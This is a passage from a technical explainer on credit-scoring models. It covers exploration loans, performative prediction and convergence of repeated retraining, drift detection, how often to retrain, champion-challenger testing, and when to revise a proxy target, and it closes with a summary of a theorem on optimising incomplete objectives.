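which means when q is above about 5%. The numbers are invented, but a lender could replace them with its own.

The lender can reduce the cost by exploring near its cut-off. At a 15% risk the expected loss is only £30 a loan, or £2,400 for 80, though those loans reveal less about people further from the cut-off. The lender should choose applicants at random within each risk band and record each one's chance of being chosen. If it picks 80 of the 400, each outcome represents five people when developers refit the model. If loan officers hand-pick the applicants who seem most promising, the sample will make the whole group look safer than it is.

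A system that maximises only the profit on each decision will never approve these loans, because each has an expected value of −£130. Its objective leaves out the benefit that comes later, when a better model approves good customers whom the old one would have refused. Developers can program a system to value information as well as immediate profit, but somebody still has to decide how much a better future model is worth.

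That decision belongs with whoever is responsible for the loan portfolio over several years, normally the chief risk officer or a credit committee. Developers want the data but don't bear the losses. Loan officers may lose part of their bonus when a borrower defaults, as the examiners at the British lender in Dobbie and colleagues' study did. The committee should approve a fixed budget in advance, and the bank's independent validators should check that the sample is large enough to answer the question. Otherwise, a manager who sees 20 unexpected defaults may end the experiment just before it becomes useful.

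The committee also has to consider the borrowers. Sixty people would get and repay a loan they had been refused, but twenty would default and could face fees, stress and damaged credit records. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) note in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* that learning by exploration can raise ethical concerns, citing a bail decision that depends on a coin flip. A lottery for a small loan is less troubling, but the lender should still exclude people for whom a default would be ruinous, and could waive late charges. Making the loans smaller would also limit the harm, but small loans are easier to repay, so the results would be less informative about ordinary loans.

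### Predictions that change outcomes

Performative prediction is prediction that changes the behaviour or outcomes it predicts. For example, a credit score can affect whether someone repays. Perdomo and colleagues set out the mathematical framework in 2020, and Valdrighi and colleagues build on it in both of their papers.

Applicants may react to a lender's model before they apply. Some will improve their finances, for example by paying down a credit card. Their features change, but a given set of features still implies the same risk. Others will change only what the lender sees, perhaps by moving a debt to an account it does not check. The same features then imply a higher risk than before, so the old model underestimates the risk.

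The lender's decisions can also affect whether borrowers repay, and Pagan and colleagues include such effects in their classification of feedback loops. Baumann, a co-author, presents the classification as an explanation of how biases grow over time. Exploration loans address only the missing records. If a high interest rate pushes some borrowers into default, a lender that accepts everyone will record the defaults accurately but still not know how many the rate caused.

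### When repeated retraining settles down

Most lenders respond to changes in their borrowers by refitting the model, which may change the borrowers again. In theoretical work this cycle is called repeated risk minimisation. The lender uses a model θₜ, collects the data that result, and picks the next model to minimise the average loss on those data:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θₜ),

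where D(θₜ) is the population of applicants and outcomes that appears when θₜ is in use. Each refit treats this population as fixed, although the new model may change it.

According to a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues, which Valdrighi and colleagues restate, the process converges to a stable model if

εβ / γ < 1.

- ε is the sensitivity of the population. It limits how far applicants and outcomes can shift when the model's parameters move by one unit.
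- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how much a record's pull on the parameters can change when the record itself changes by one unit.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, or how steeply it curves upwards around the best fit. With a sharper curve, the same pull moves the parameters less.

The formula comes from tracing a difference between two models through one round of retraining. If the models differ by one unit, the populations they produce differ by at most ε. The loss gradients then differ by at most εβ, and the refitted models by at most εβ/γ. When this ratio is below 1, each round brings the models closer together.

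For a numerical example, suppose a model predicts a single default rate for all borrowers and the lender charges more interest when the prediction is higher. Dearer loans are harder to repay, so the actual rate, in per cent, is

8 + k × (predicted rate − 8).

The lender refits by minimising half the squared error. Then β and γ both equal 1 and ε equals k, so the condition is simply that k is below 1. Starting from a prediction of 9%, successive refits give these predictions:

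| Refit | k = 0.5 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 9.00% | 9.00% |
| 1 | 8.50% | 9.50% |
| 2 | 8.25% | 10.25% |
| 3 | 8.13% | 11.38% |
| 4 | 8.06% | 13.06% |
| 5 | 8.03% | 15.59% |

When k is 0.5, the model's one-point error halves with each refit and the prediction settles at 8%. When k is 1.5, each refit raises the interest rate, which causes more defaults, which raise the next prediction. Anyone who saw only the records might conclude that the applicants themselves were becoming riskier.

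The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system with a ratio above 1 may still settle, although this one does not. A lender would also struggle to measure ε, because it would have to see how the population responds to different models. Developers can make convergence more likely by penalising large weights, which increases γ and makes each update smaller, but the resulting model fits the current data less closely.

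### A stable model can be a bad one

Valdrighi and colleagues distinguish a performatively stable model, which has the lowest loss of any model on the population it produces, from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest loss when each possible model is evaluated on the population that model would produce. Repeated retraining searches for the stable model, which can be far from the optimal one.

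In the converging example, the actual default rate is 4% plus half the predicted rate. At the stable prediction of 8%, exactly 8% of borrowers default, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. If the lender instead predicted zero and charged everyone its lowest rate, only 4% would default. The prediction would be four points too low, yet its average squared error would be 0.040, compared with 0.074 for the stable model, because fewer borrowers would default. Ordinary retraining would replace this better model, raising the prediction to 4% at the first refit, then to 6%, 7% and eventually 8%.

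The lender might still prefer the higher rates if the extra interest outweighed the defaults. Even a performatively optimal model is optimal only for the loss function someone chose. But a manager cannot tell whether the higher rates are better for the lender by checking that predictions match outcomes, because at 8% they match perfectly. To find out, the lender would have to offer a lower rate to some borrowers chosen at random and compare their repayment with that of the others.

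### How a loan changes the next credit score

Loans also affect borrowers' later applications. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu et al., 2018) models this effect by assuming that repayment raises a borrower's credit score, default lowers it by twice as much, and refusal leaves it unchanged. If a repayment adds 75 points and a default takes away 150, an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying gains 30 points on average from getting the loan, while one with a 60% chance loses 15. The break-even point is a two-thirds chance of repaying.

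This explains why lending more to a disadvantaged group can harm it. A lender that relaxes its cut-off to equalise approval rates may lend to people below the break-even point, which lowers the group's average score. This also makes the exploration loans look better for the borrowers than for the lender. A borrower with a 25% risk of default costs the lender £130 on average but gains about 19 points on average, although one in four such borrowers would default and lose 150 points.

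*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* adapts the model to examine when a fairer lending policy would also leave the lender better off, once scores have changed. Suppose our lender is considering an applicant at its break-even risk of 12%. The loan brings no expected profit today. But if the applicant repays, as happens 88% of the time, and the risk falls to 8%, the next loan will bring an expected £40. Accepting the applicant is therefore worth about £35 in future business, which the lender would lose by refusing. An applicant slightly above 12% may be worth a small loss now for the same reason, if the borrower comes back to the same lender.

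The researchers tested this idea with US credit scores for white and Black consumers and a simulated pool of 500,000 applicants. They compared policies that gave increasing weight to the group with the higher refusal rate. When a repayment added 75 points, a default subtracted 150 and a refusal subtracted 50, the policies that gave fairness little or no weight were poor choices. The lender could have reduced its later losses and refused fewer Black applicants by lowering their minimum score from about 655 to about 580, without changing the minimum for white applicants. When a repayment added only 37.5 points, the corresponding minimum was about 620.

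The result depends on the type of fairness the lender pursues. When the lender instead tried to equalise refusal rates, it also raised the minimum score for white applicants, who made up 88% of the pool. The loss of good customers in this larger group outweighed the gain, so the lender did best by giving fairness no weight. The simulation covers only one round of changes in scores. The law may also forbid a lender to set different minimums for different groups.

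A team that monitors a model only by its accuracy can report progress while borrowers become worse off. In one variant, the researchers assumed that scores could only fall, by 150 points after a default, and that wrongly refusing someone counted as much as wrongly accepting someone. As the lender accepted more Black applicants who were likely to default, their scores dropped and their average chance of repaying fell. But the lender's accuracy improved, because more of its later refusals were correct. The same policy brought no improvement when measured by the lender's gains and losses on its loans.

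### Retraining against the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues propose robust retraining, a method for retraining a model when outcomes are missing and people also react to the model. It uses the recorded outcomes of accepted applicants as usual. For each refused applicant, it uses a range for the probability of repayment and penalises a candidate model roughly as if the true probability were at whichever end of the range is worse for that model.

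The range for a refused applicant's chance of repaying comes from similar people the lender has accepted. Suppose a refused applicant is half a unit from an accepted one on a scale that combines their features, and the accepted applicant has an 85% chance of repaying. If the chance can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit, the refused applicant's must be between 77.5% and 92.5%. The range narrows as the lender accepts a wider variety of people.

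In the earlier example with θ between 0 and 5, ordinary retraining moved θ to 5. If the lender knows nothing about the refused applicants and assumes their chance of repaying could be anything from 0 to 100%, robust retraining gives a θ of about 0.11, very close to the best value of zero. But any θ above zero still refuses everyone with x = −1, so the lender's decisions would be just as bad as with θ = 5. If the lender knows that the chance of repaying changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of x, the range for these applicants narrows to 70% to 100%. Robust retraining then gives θ = 0, and the lender approves everyone.

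In general, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that robust retraining eventually stays within

κ / (1 − η)

of the stable model that a lender with every outcome would reach. Here η is the ratio εβ/γ, which must be below 1, and κ is the largest gap that the missing outcomes can cause in a single refit. If η is 0.5, the model ends up within 2κ of the stable one. If η is 0.9, the limit is 10κ. The proof does not show that the model settles at a single point, and the stable model it stays near may not be a good one.

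The researchers also ran a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Robust retraining came closer than the alternatives to the full-information stable model, and its prediction loss closely matched that of a model trained on every outcome. Adding records of accepted borrowers from earlier rounds to ordinary retraining hardly helped, because those records had the same gap.

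The main practical difficulty is finding the limit on how fast repayment can change between similar applicants. The main simulation assumed that the lender knew this limit. A lender with a fixed cut-off cannot work it out from accepted borrowers alone, because two theories can give the same predictions for everyone it accepted but different ones for everyone it refused. An expert could supply a cautious figure, or the lender could estimate one by accepting some applicants at random.

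In another test, the researchers estimated the limit from 2,000 random acceptances. Their estimate was 0.287, nearly twice the true value of 0.15, but the model's loss rose by only 0.001. The lender in the worked example would normally refuse about 800 of those 2,000 applicants. If their average risk were 25%, lending to them would cost £104,000.

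## How often to retrain the model

Refitting a lending model cannot make it fully current, because its labels arrive late. Under the example lender's 12-month outcome condition, no loan can count as good until it is a year old. If the lender refits the model in January 2026, the newest loans with complete labels date from January 2025. Amed and colleagues point out that a default model with this outcome condition relies on year-old data the day it goes live. Testing and approval add to the delay.

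Retraining the model monthly instead of yearly reduces the average age of its newest training loans by less than a third. With yearly retraining, those loans are 12 months old just after a refit and 24 months old just before the next, so their average age is 18 months. With monthly retraining, the average is about 12.5 months.

The lender has to wait until all of a month's loans have had their 12 months before adding any of them to the records, because bad outcomes become clear first. A loan made in March can turn bad by July, but it cannot count as good until the following March. If the lender added each loan as soon as its outcome was clear, the only March loans in the records for most of a year would be bad ones, and a model updated on them would overestimate the risk of similar applicants.

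### Early-warning labels

The condition that Amed and colleagues used for Indian vehicle loans, 30 days overdue within three months, delivers labels nine months sooner.

The early label is a less accurate measure of what the lender cares about. Suppose that 300 of a month's 6,000 borrowers eventually default, and that 360 are 30 days overdue at some point in the first three months. If 150 of those 360 go on to meet the 90-day condition, the early label catches half of the defaults, and 210 of the people it marks as bad recover. Fitting the model to this label would also be a target revision, not just a refit.

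Early arrears work better as a warning than as the model's target. If 6% of borrowers normally fall 30 days behind in the first three months, but 8% of the newest borrowers do, something has probably changed. Staff can see this nine months before the 12-month labels are complete, and can tighten the cut-off or investigate without changing the target.

### Telling change from chance

Default rates also vary by luck. If each of 6,000 borrowers has a 5% chance of defaulting, the standard error of the month's default rate, which measures its typical random variation, is

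√(0.05 × 0.95 / 6,000) ≈ 0.0028,

or 0.28 percentage points. Suppose the lender sees a rate of 5.4%, which means 324 defaults where it expected 300. That is 1.4 standard errors above normal. Chance alone would produce a rate at least this high in about one month in 13, so a manager who checks every month should expect a false alarm of this size about once a year.

If the rate stays at 5.4% for three months, the evidence is much stronger. On 18,000 loans the standard error is 0.16 points, and chance alone would produce a rise this large less than 1% of the time. Real default rates vary somewhat more than this calculation suggests, because it treats borrowers as independent, and an event such as a factory closure can push many of them into default together.

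The noise is worse in small groups. Among 300 borrowers with a true risk of 8%, the standard error is 1.6 points, so chance alone could easily produce an observed rate between 5% and 11%. A model that gave heavy weight to the latest month could put such a group above the 10% cut-off one month and below it the next, refusing applicants in the first month because of chance variation in other borrowers' defaults.

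### Two kinds of drift

A real rise in defaults can come from a change in who applies or in how similar people repay. Suppose the lender's accepted borrowers fall into three bands with average default risks of 3%, 5% and 9%. If 40% of borrowers are in the safest band, 40% in the middle and 20% in the riskiest, the overall default rate is 5%. If the shares become 30%, 40% and 30%, the rate rises to 5.6%, although every prediction is still correct.

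Lenders often measure a change in the mix of people with the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of people in band i when developers built the model and qᵢ is the share now. In this example the index is about 0.07. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large change. Ng and colleagues use a formula of the same form, called information value, to measure how differently defaulters and other borrowers are spread across the bands of a feature. The stability index needs no repayment outcomes, so a lender can calculate it on this week's applications.

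Measuring a change in how people repay takes longer. One method is to train a second model on recent loans, then compare it with the model in use on other recent loans that neither was trained on. The difference in their scores, usually AUC (a ranking measure on which 0.5 is no better than chance), is called the oracle gap. A large gap means that recent loans contain a pattern the old model lacks. But the test needs complete labels, so if those take 12 months, it describes borrowers who applied at least a year ago.

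If only the mix of applicants has changed, retraining may achieve little. The lender should decide whether it still wants the same total risk, and check whether its records include enough people like the new applicants. If similar people now repay differently, the lender has reason to retrain, and perhaps to drop older loans that would obscure the new pattern. If defaults have risen by about the same proportion for everyone, recalibration may be enough.

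### An audit before retraining

Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, propose five tests to distinguish these cases. "Proxy-labeled" means the recorded outcome, such as default, stands in for the credit risk the lender cares about. Four of the tests cover how well the old model ranks new borrowers, the oracle gap, how closely predicted risks match default rates, and whether individual features still relate to default as before. The fifth adds an artificial change to the data to check whether the other tests detect it.

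The researchers fixed their thresholds before interpreting any results, so they could not adjust the definition of "large" to suit the findings. They treat a fall in AUC of less than 0.02 as stable, for example, and an oracle gap of 0.05 or more as large. They also suggest responses:

| Finding | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Ranking and feature relations stable, small oracle gap | Routine monitoring |
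| Predicted risks at the wrong level, but one shift for everyone corrects most of the error | Test a recalibration before retraining |
| Ranking stable, but a large oracle gap or unstable feature relations | Recalibrate and investigate |
| Predicted risks still wrong after the shift, and a large oracle gap | Retrain or escalate |

A test of the protocol applied models trained on 2013 loans from LendingClub, a US platform for personal loans, to its 2016 loans. The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, but the old models ranked the 2016 borrowers as well as they had ranked the 2013 borrowers. Models trained on 2016 loans had an AUC only about 0.013 higher on average. The old models' predicted risks were off by 7 to 8 percentage points, and adding the same constant to every borrower's predicted log-odds removed 64% to 93% of that error.

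A shift of that size multiplies an applicant's odds of default by about 1.6, so an applicant with a predicted risk of 8% has an actual risk of about 12.5%. A lender that used a 10% cut-off and monitored only how well its model ranked applicants would have approved such people without noticing the problem.

Recalibration looks like the right response here, with two reservations. Shoeibi and colleagues used the actual 2016 default rate to make the shift, which a lender would not know until the loans had matured. The rise in defaults may also be partly an artefact, because the data set leaves out loans that had no final status yet. If many of the 2016 loans were still running normally when LendingClub compiled the records, leaving them out would inflate that year's default rate. The researchers could not determine whether this had happened.

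The tests clearly detected only the strongest planted change, which altered 9.2% of the labels, and only with one of the three types of model. An audit that finds no change therefore rules out a large change in how people repay, but not a modest one. The researchers have not tested whether lenders that follow the suggested responses do better.

### What a refit costs

Retraining takes staff time as well as computing power. Someone has to clean the data, test the model and put it into use, and each new version may contain a mistake. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) weigh these drawbacks against the consequences of the errors that an ageing model makes.

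Suppose a refit costs the lender £40,000. Suppose also that, with each month since the last refit, the model approves two more defaulters a month in place of two good borrowers. Each such swap costs £1,000, made up of £880 lost and £120 not earned, so the monthly cost of using the old model grows by £2,000 every month. If the lender refits every m months, its average monthly cost is

40,000 / m + 1,000 × (m − 1).

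| Months between refits | Average monthly cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | £40,000 |
| 3 | £15,333 |
| 6 | £11,667 |
| 12 | £14,333 |
| 24 | £24,667 |

The cheapest interval is √(2 × 40,000 / 2,000), or just over six months. Because of the square root, errors in the estimates have less effect on the interval. If a refit costs four times what the lender estimated, the best interval only doubles. Refitting every month, however, would cost more than three times as much as refitting every six months.

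Regol and colleagues prove a ceiling on how many refits can be worthwhile over T periods. In terms of this example, it is

T − √(c / g),

where c is the cost of a refit and g is the most that one extra month of data can save per month. Over a year, the lender's ceiling is 12 − √20, which allows at most seven refits. This is well above the two that the table favours, so the formula is most useful for ruling retraining out. If a refit cost more than £242,000, the ceiling would fall below one, and the lender should leave the model alone for the year.

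### Schedules, alarms and continuous updating

A fixed schedule lets developers and validators plan their work, but it may refit the model when nothing has changed or leave a poor one in use for months after a shock. An alarm that triggers retraining whenever it detects drift responds faster. But drift alone does not show that a refit is worth the expense, and Regol and colleagues found that such alarms triggered retraining far too often when retraining was expensive.

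One proposed method forecasts how accurate the current model and a retrained one would be, using the results of perhaps 10 to 20 earlier models or data sets, and allows for uncertainty in the forecast. It outperformed the alternatives on seven data sets, two of them synthetic. A forecast based on past drift is likely to be less useful in a sudden recession, when a lender most needs to know whether to retrain.

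Continuous updating suits systems that get their results quickly. A website can record within seconds whether a user clicked, but a lender that judges loans after 12 months would be updating its model every day with results from loans made a year earlier. Staff would also have little time to check each version, and where predictions affect repayment, repeated retraining can make the model less accurate.

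For most lenders, it makes sense to schedule a review once or twice a year and set alarms that can trigger one earlier. A person should then decide whether to recalibrate the model, refit it or leave it unchanged.

### Lenders in Kenya

Retraining frequency varies widely even within one market. In *Risk, Data, Alignment*, Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026) studied credit scoring in Nairobi over nine months in 2025 and interviewed 30 people, many of them from banks and start-ups. A data scientist at one large bank said the bank updated its behavioural models, which predict how existing customers will repay, every month. A start-up that the researchers call Moonshot, which builds scores for other lenders and runs a loan marketplace, updated its models less regularly. It had at least 15 models, for products from seven-day loans to two-year loans and car finance.

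Moonshot's data science lead said the company relied more on getting its basic assumptions about borrowers' psychology right than on constant updates. Its first model for new applicants helps to explain why. The model judged them by how much money had passed through their accounts in the past six months, and only about 20% of the borrowers repaid. People with a high cash flow turned out not to mind small penalties. Many had loans from five or six lenders and chose whom to pay first. Moonshot then drew more on surveys and focus groups, and began to vary the size of a loan with the borrower's risk instead of just approving or refusing it.

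Refitting the first model would have reduced the weight on cash flow, but would not have explained why these borrowers didn't pay. However, good assumptions can go out of date, especially when borrowers learn how a score works. At one bank, customers realised that using their accounts more often raised their credit limits. The bank then capped this effect, checked what each customer could afford and based 85% of the final score on credit bureau data.

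This kind of gaming changes how features relate to default, a form of drift, because a busy account no longer predicts default as it did. Retraining can correct for this only once the loans have matured, and by then borrowers may have found another feature to exploit. Countermeasures can also catch innocent people. Moonshot treats many applications from one phone under different numbers as suspicious, but poorer Kenyans often share phones.

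The study records what practitioners said about their work and does not compare the results of different retraining schedules. Differences in loan length may justify some of the variation in schedules. The outcome of a seven-day loan is known within weeks, so monthly retraining adds new information, which it would not do for a two-year loan.

### Champions and challengers

However often the lender retrains, it should test each challenger and the champion (the model in use) on the same loans. These loans should be newer than those in the training data, because a random sample from the same period would not show how well the models perform when conditions change. If the lender reserves its newest three months of labelled loans for the test, it has to train the challengers on loans at least 15 months old.

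Amed and colleagues tested this approach by replaying old loans in order, as if they were new. They divided each of three data sets into 12 periods, using months for the US personal loans and the Indian vehicle loans, and quarters for the US small-business loans. Before each new period, software trained challengers using four types of model and two choices of training window. The winner then scored that period's loans. For comparison, they also kept the original model in use without updates.

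| AUC | Original model, period 1 | Original model, period 12 | Updated model, period 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US personal loans | 0.697 | 0.679 | 0.701 |
| US small-business loans | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.948 |
| Indian vehicle loans | 0.657 | 0.599 | 0.628 |

(For the Indian loans, the study's summary gives the updated model 0.725, but the monthly results and the stated gain of about three points support 0.628.)

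Updating the model helped in all three cases, most in the small-business loans, where the 12 periods covered three years. For the personal loans, the 30% of borrowers that the updated model ranked as riskiest included 55.4% of the defaulters, compared with 53.2% for the original model. The personal-loan system tested models every month but used only seven different ones in 12 months, because the current model sometimes performed best again.

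The study supports updating the model over never updating it, but does not establish how often, since the researchers did not compare monthly refits with quarterly or annual ones. They report no margins of error, and their data include only approved loans. Their comparison also relies mainly on AUC, which measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk. A model could have the highest AUC and still overstate everyone's risk, which is a concern here because the default rate for the personal loans fell from 18.6% in the training data to 11.8% in the later period.

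Testing many challengers also makes it more likely that one will beat the champion by luck. Suppose eight challengers are no better than the champion and each has a 5% chance of looking convincingly better by luck. If their results were independent, there would be a 34% chance that at least one did so in a given month. The results of models trained on similar data are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but the winner's margin will still tend to overstate its advantage. In the published algorithm, a challenger wins if its AUC is higher by any amount. A lender can guard against lucky winners by requiring a minimum margin and confirming the result on loans that weren't used to choose the winner.

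A replay also leaves out applicants whom the old model refused and the challenger would accept. A trial on a small, random share of live applications would include them, but under the 12-month condition its results would take another year.

### How small declines add up

A lender may accept a slightly worse model because it is easier to explain or doesn't need an expensive data feed. But if each new model is allowed to be a little worse than the last, the losses can add up. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this problem in software that helps diagnose disease. They call it bio-creep, a term from drug trials.

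The simulation measures the share of ill patients that the software detects and the share of healthy patients that it clears. An update passes if it is better on one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other. Each proposed update is 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that gets worse alternates from one update to the next. If the first version scores 90% on both, the results are as follows.

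| Updates approved | Ill patients detected | Healthy patients cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 91.25% |
| 2 | 88.75% | 88.75% |
| 8 | 85% | 85% |
| 20 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Every update meets the rule when compared with the version before it, but after 20 updates the software is 12.5 points worse on both measures. The same could happen to a credit model, which would be classifying defaulters and good borrowers instead of ill and healthy patients.

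Comparing each update with the original would stop the decline at the second update, which is worse than the original on both measures. But this comparison is not sufficient either, because if the software had meanwhile improved to 95% on both measures, a new version that scored 86% and 91% would still pass. Feng and colleagues therefore require each update to be acceptable against every version approved so far. In their simulations, this rule controlled the decline without greatly reducing the chance of approving real improvements.

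*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that methods for approving model updates lose their control over errors if they assume a stable population and the data change over time, as lending data do. A lender can still keep a working copy of every approved version and score them all on its newest labelled loans. If a three-year-old model beats the current one on this year's borrowers, the lender has a problem that a comparison with last month's model would not have revealed.

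### What the approver should see

The person who approves an update should first see whether the developers want it because the applicants changed, because their repayment changed, or only because a refit was scheduled. The approver should also see the dates of the newest labelled loans and the number of defaults in the test, because a gain measured on 60 defaults is much weaker evidence than the same gain on 900. The approver also needs to know how many challenger models the developers tried.

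The results should compare the challenger with the current model, a recalibrated copy of the current model and the earlier approved versions, all on the same loans. The recalibrated copy shows how much of the improvement the lender could get without changing anyone's rank. For each model, the approver should see the AUC and the predicted and actual default rates by risk band, all with margins of error. The approver should also see how the test dealt with refused applicants.

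The approver should also see whose decisions would change. Suppose the old and new models each approve 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, but the new one refuses 400 people the old one would have accepted and accepts 400 the old one would have refused. The approval rate is the same, but 800 people get a different decision. If most of the newly refused applicants are self-employed, the approver can ask whether their repayment has really worsened or whether a few bad months have distorted the estimate. A sample of these applications would help, as would a plan for restoring the old model if early arrears rise.

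Sometimes the right decision is to reject every candidate model. On the Indian vehicle loans, the AUC of the updated system fell from 0.657 to 0.628 over the year, even though it was compared with new candidates every month. When retraining on newer data no longer restores a model's performance, the approver should ask whether the lender needs different information about applicants or should predict a different outcome.

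## When to revise the target

Retraining brings a model's predictions closer to the recorded outcomes, whether or not those are the right outcomes to predict. Suppose a lender labels a loan bad once it is 60 days overdue, and approves applicants whose estimated risk of a bad loan is 10% or less. Among self-employed borrowers, 12% run that late at some point, but only 5% fail to repay in the end. If the lender has records of 100 such borrowers, there is about a one-in-three chance that it estimates their risk at 10% or less and approves the next self-employed applicants. With records of 1,000, the chance is about 3%. More data makes the lender almost certain to reject these applicants by mistake, because its estimate settles on the 12% who pay late when it needed the 5% who fail to repay.

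Let z be the recorded label and y the outcome the lender cares about. Refitting moves the prediction f(x) towards P(z = 1 | x), the probability of a bad label for someone with features x. Adding more loans doesn't change the gap between that probability and P(y = 1 | x), so somebody has to revise the target to close it.

### How a good target goes stale

A target can also be right when the lender chooses it and become wrong later. In 1994 the management scholars Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta argued that measures of performance "run down", meaning they gradually stop separating good performers from bad ones. *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) summarises the four processes in their account.

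In positive learning, people improve until nearly everyone does well. If automatic payments cut a lender's default rate from 5% to 0.5%, a month's 6,000 loans would include only 30 defaults, from which developers could learn little about who is risky. Meyer (2003) adds in *The running down of performance measures* that even genuine improvement usually shrinks the differences between people.

In perverse learning, people discover what the measure covers and improve only that. The British health service agreed that no patient should wait more than two years for an operation. Waits were counted from the first hospital consultation, so hospitals postponed the consultation, which reduced reported waits even though patients waited as long as before.

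Selection removes the poor performers, and those who remain resemble one another. A lender narrows its own records this way whenever it refuses risky applicants. Suppression means ignoring real differences, as a bank would if it recorded every renegotiated loan as good.

A measure can also fail because conditions change. The percentage of crimes that the Dutch police solved fell, even though they were arresting and prosecuting more people. Crime had become more violent, but the measure counted serious and minor offences equally. The police were also catching more groups who had committed a single crime together, which lowered the number of solved crimes per arrest. The researchers cited by van Thiel and Leeuw concluded that the police were doing their job and that the measure needed replacing.

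For lenders, the change is often a new product or law. A 12-month window that works for two-year loans will miss most of the repayment problems in six-year ones. A cap on interest rates changes which borrowers are profitable, and one such cap led a Chinese lender to bring back loan officers. An organisation's goals may also change, even if nobody is gaming the current target. According to *Learning to Game the System* (Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos, 2020), General Electric overhauled its staff evaluations from time to time, starting in the 1970s, to emphasise new goals such as profitability or quality control.

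### Twenty years of job-training measures

Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, followed one set of measures from the early 1980s. A 1982 law gave more than 620 American training centres wide discretion over how to help disadvantaged people find work. The aim was for trainees to earn more than they would have without the training. The Department of Labor could not observe that difference directly, and a randomised study of only 16 centres took seven years and cost, by one estimate, over $21 million. So the department used a quick substitute, the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their file. Centres that beat their standard received extra money.

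Centres in a previous programme could exploit this measure because they decided when to close a file. Some kept files open for two or three years after their last contact with the person. The department now required centres to close a file after 90 days without training.

On average, the centres adapted by closing the files of employed trainees at once, waiting up to 90 days for others to find work, and closing the remaining files on the last permitted day. Courty and Marschke estimate that employment rates would have been 20% lower if centres had been required to report them on the day training ended.

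Waiting to close files might have helped trainees find jobs, but the pattern at the end of the financial year suggests another motive. Centres that were well above their annual standard, or far below it, tended to close the files of unemployed trainees early, which kept them out of the next year's results. Centres only just above the standard had reason to hold those files back. The centres that most often timed file closures this way produced the smallest earnings gains per trainee, perhaps because staff spent time tracking files when they could have been training people.

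In 1990 the department began to measure employment and earnings over the three months after a trainee's file closed. It also dropped a measure of cost per employed trainee, which had discouraged longer courses. In a telephone survey, nine of the 11 administrators who answered the relevant question said their centres now stayed involved during those three months. Some paid for childcare or transport, and some pressed employers to keep people until the thirteenth week, but contact stopped after that. New rules in 2000 extended the period to six months, required a comparison of earnings before and after training, and added satisfaction surveys.

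These revisions probably made gaming harder, but each longer follow-up delayed the results, and ten years passed between the two main rounds. Courty and Marschke cannot rule out other reasons for the changes. For instance, companies that sold classroom training had lobbied against the cost measure. The researchers also had no evidence yet on whether the 2000 measures worked.

A lender's collections team could exploit its outcome condition in much the same way. If managers judge the team on how many loans reach 90 days overdue, it could offer a new loan to any borrower who is 85 days overdue and record the old one as repaid. A jump in refinancing just before day 90 would be a good reason to re-examine the target.

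### When an incomplete target does harm

The training measures left out most of what the department wanted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out mathematically when pursuing an incomplete target makes things worse. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L). People want more of each, and their true utility is U(s). Resources are scarce, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C rises as any attribute rises. The system's target includes only J of the attributes, where J < L.

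Their example is an imagined content-ranking service with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can total at most 100. The service optimises only the first two, which start at 1 each, while the other two start at 7 each.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Target | True utility |
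|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The service helps at first because it started with too little revenue and engagement. After the third row it does harm, even though its results on the target keep improving.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u},

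which contains every possible state worth at least u. The theorem requires this set to be compact for every u. Loosely, if anything pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worth less than u. Suppose also that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Then a system that fully optimises any incomplete target will eventually bring true utility down to u or lower, however low u is. In the table the damage stops at 14.1 only because no attribute can fall below zero.

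The theorem assumes a system that maximizes its target. A lender that refits a default model once a year optimizes far less than that. The theorem becomes more relevant if the lender also lets software set interest rates, credit limits and collection tactics to serve the same target.

People can prevent the decline by updating the target. The method relies on each attribute's sensitivity,

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

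which is roughly how much people gain for each unit of resources spent on it. In the first row, revenue has a sensitivity of 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5 and well-being only 1/(2 × 7) ≈ 0.07. If people put the J most sensitive attributes in the target, improving the target also improves true utility, provided the world stays close to where it was when they chose. They then have to choose again before it moves too far. If the safe distance is 2 units and the system moves at most 0.5 units a month, they must review the target at least every four months. In the third row all four sensitivities are equal, and people should switch the optimisation off.

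This guarantee needs further assumptions. U and C must be smooth and suitably curved, people must know the sensitivities, and the system must reduce well-being only when doing so frees resources for revenue or engagement. Without the last assumption, the best protection against the worst case is to switch the system off immediately. A lender would struggle to say what one more approved loan is worth compared with £100 of profit, let alone calculate a safe distance. But the theory does give the lender a reason to review the target more often when the system changes faster.

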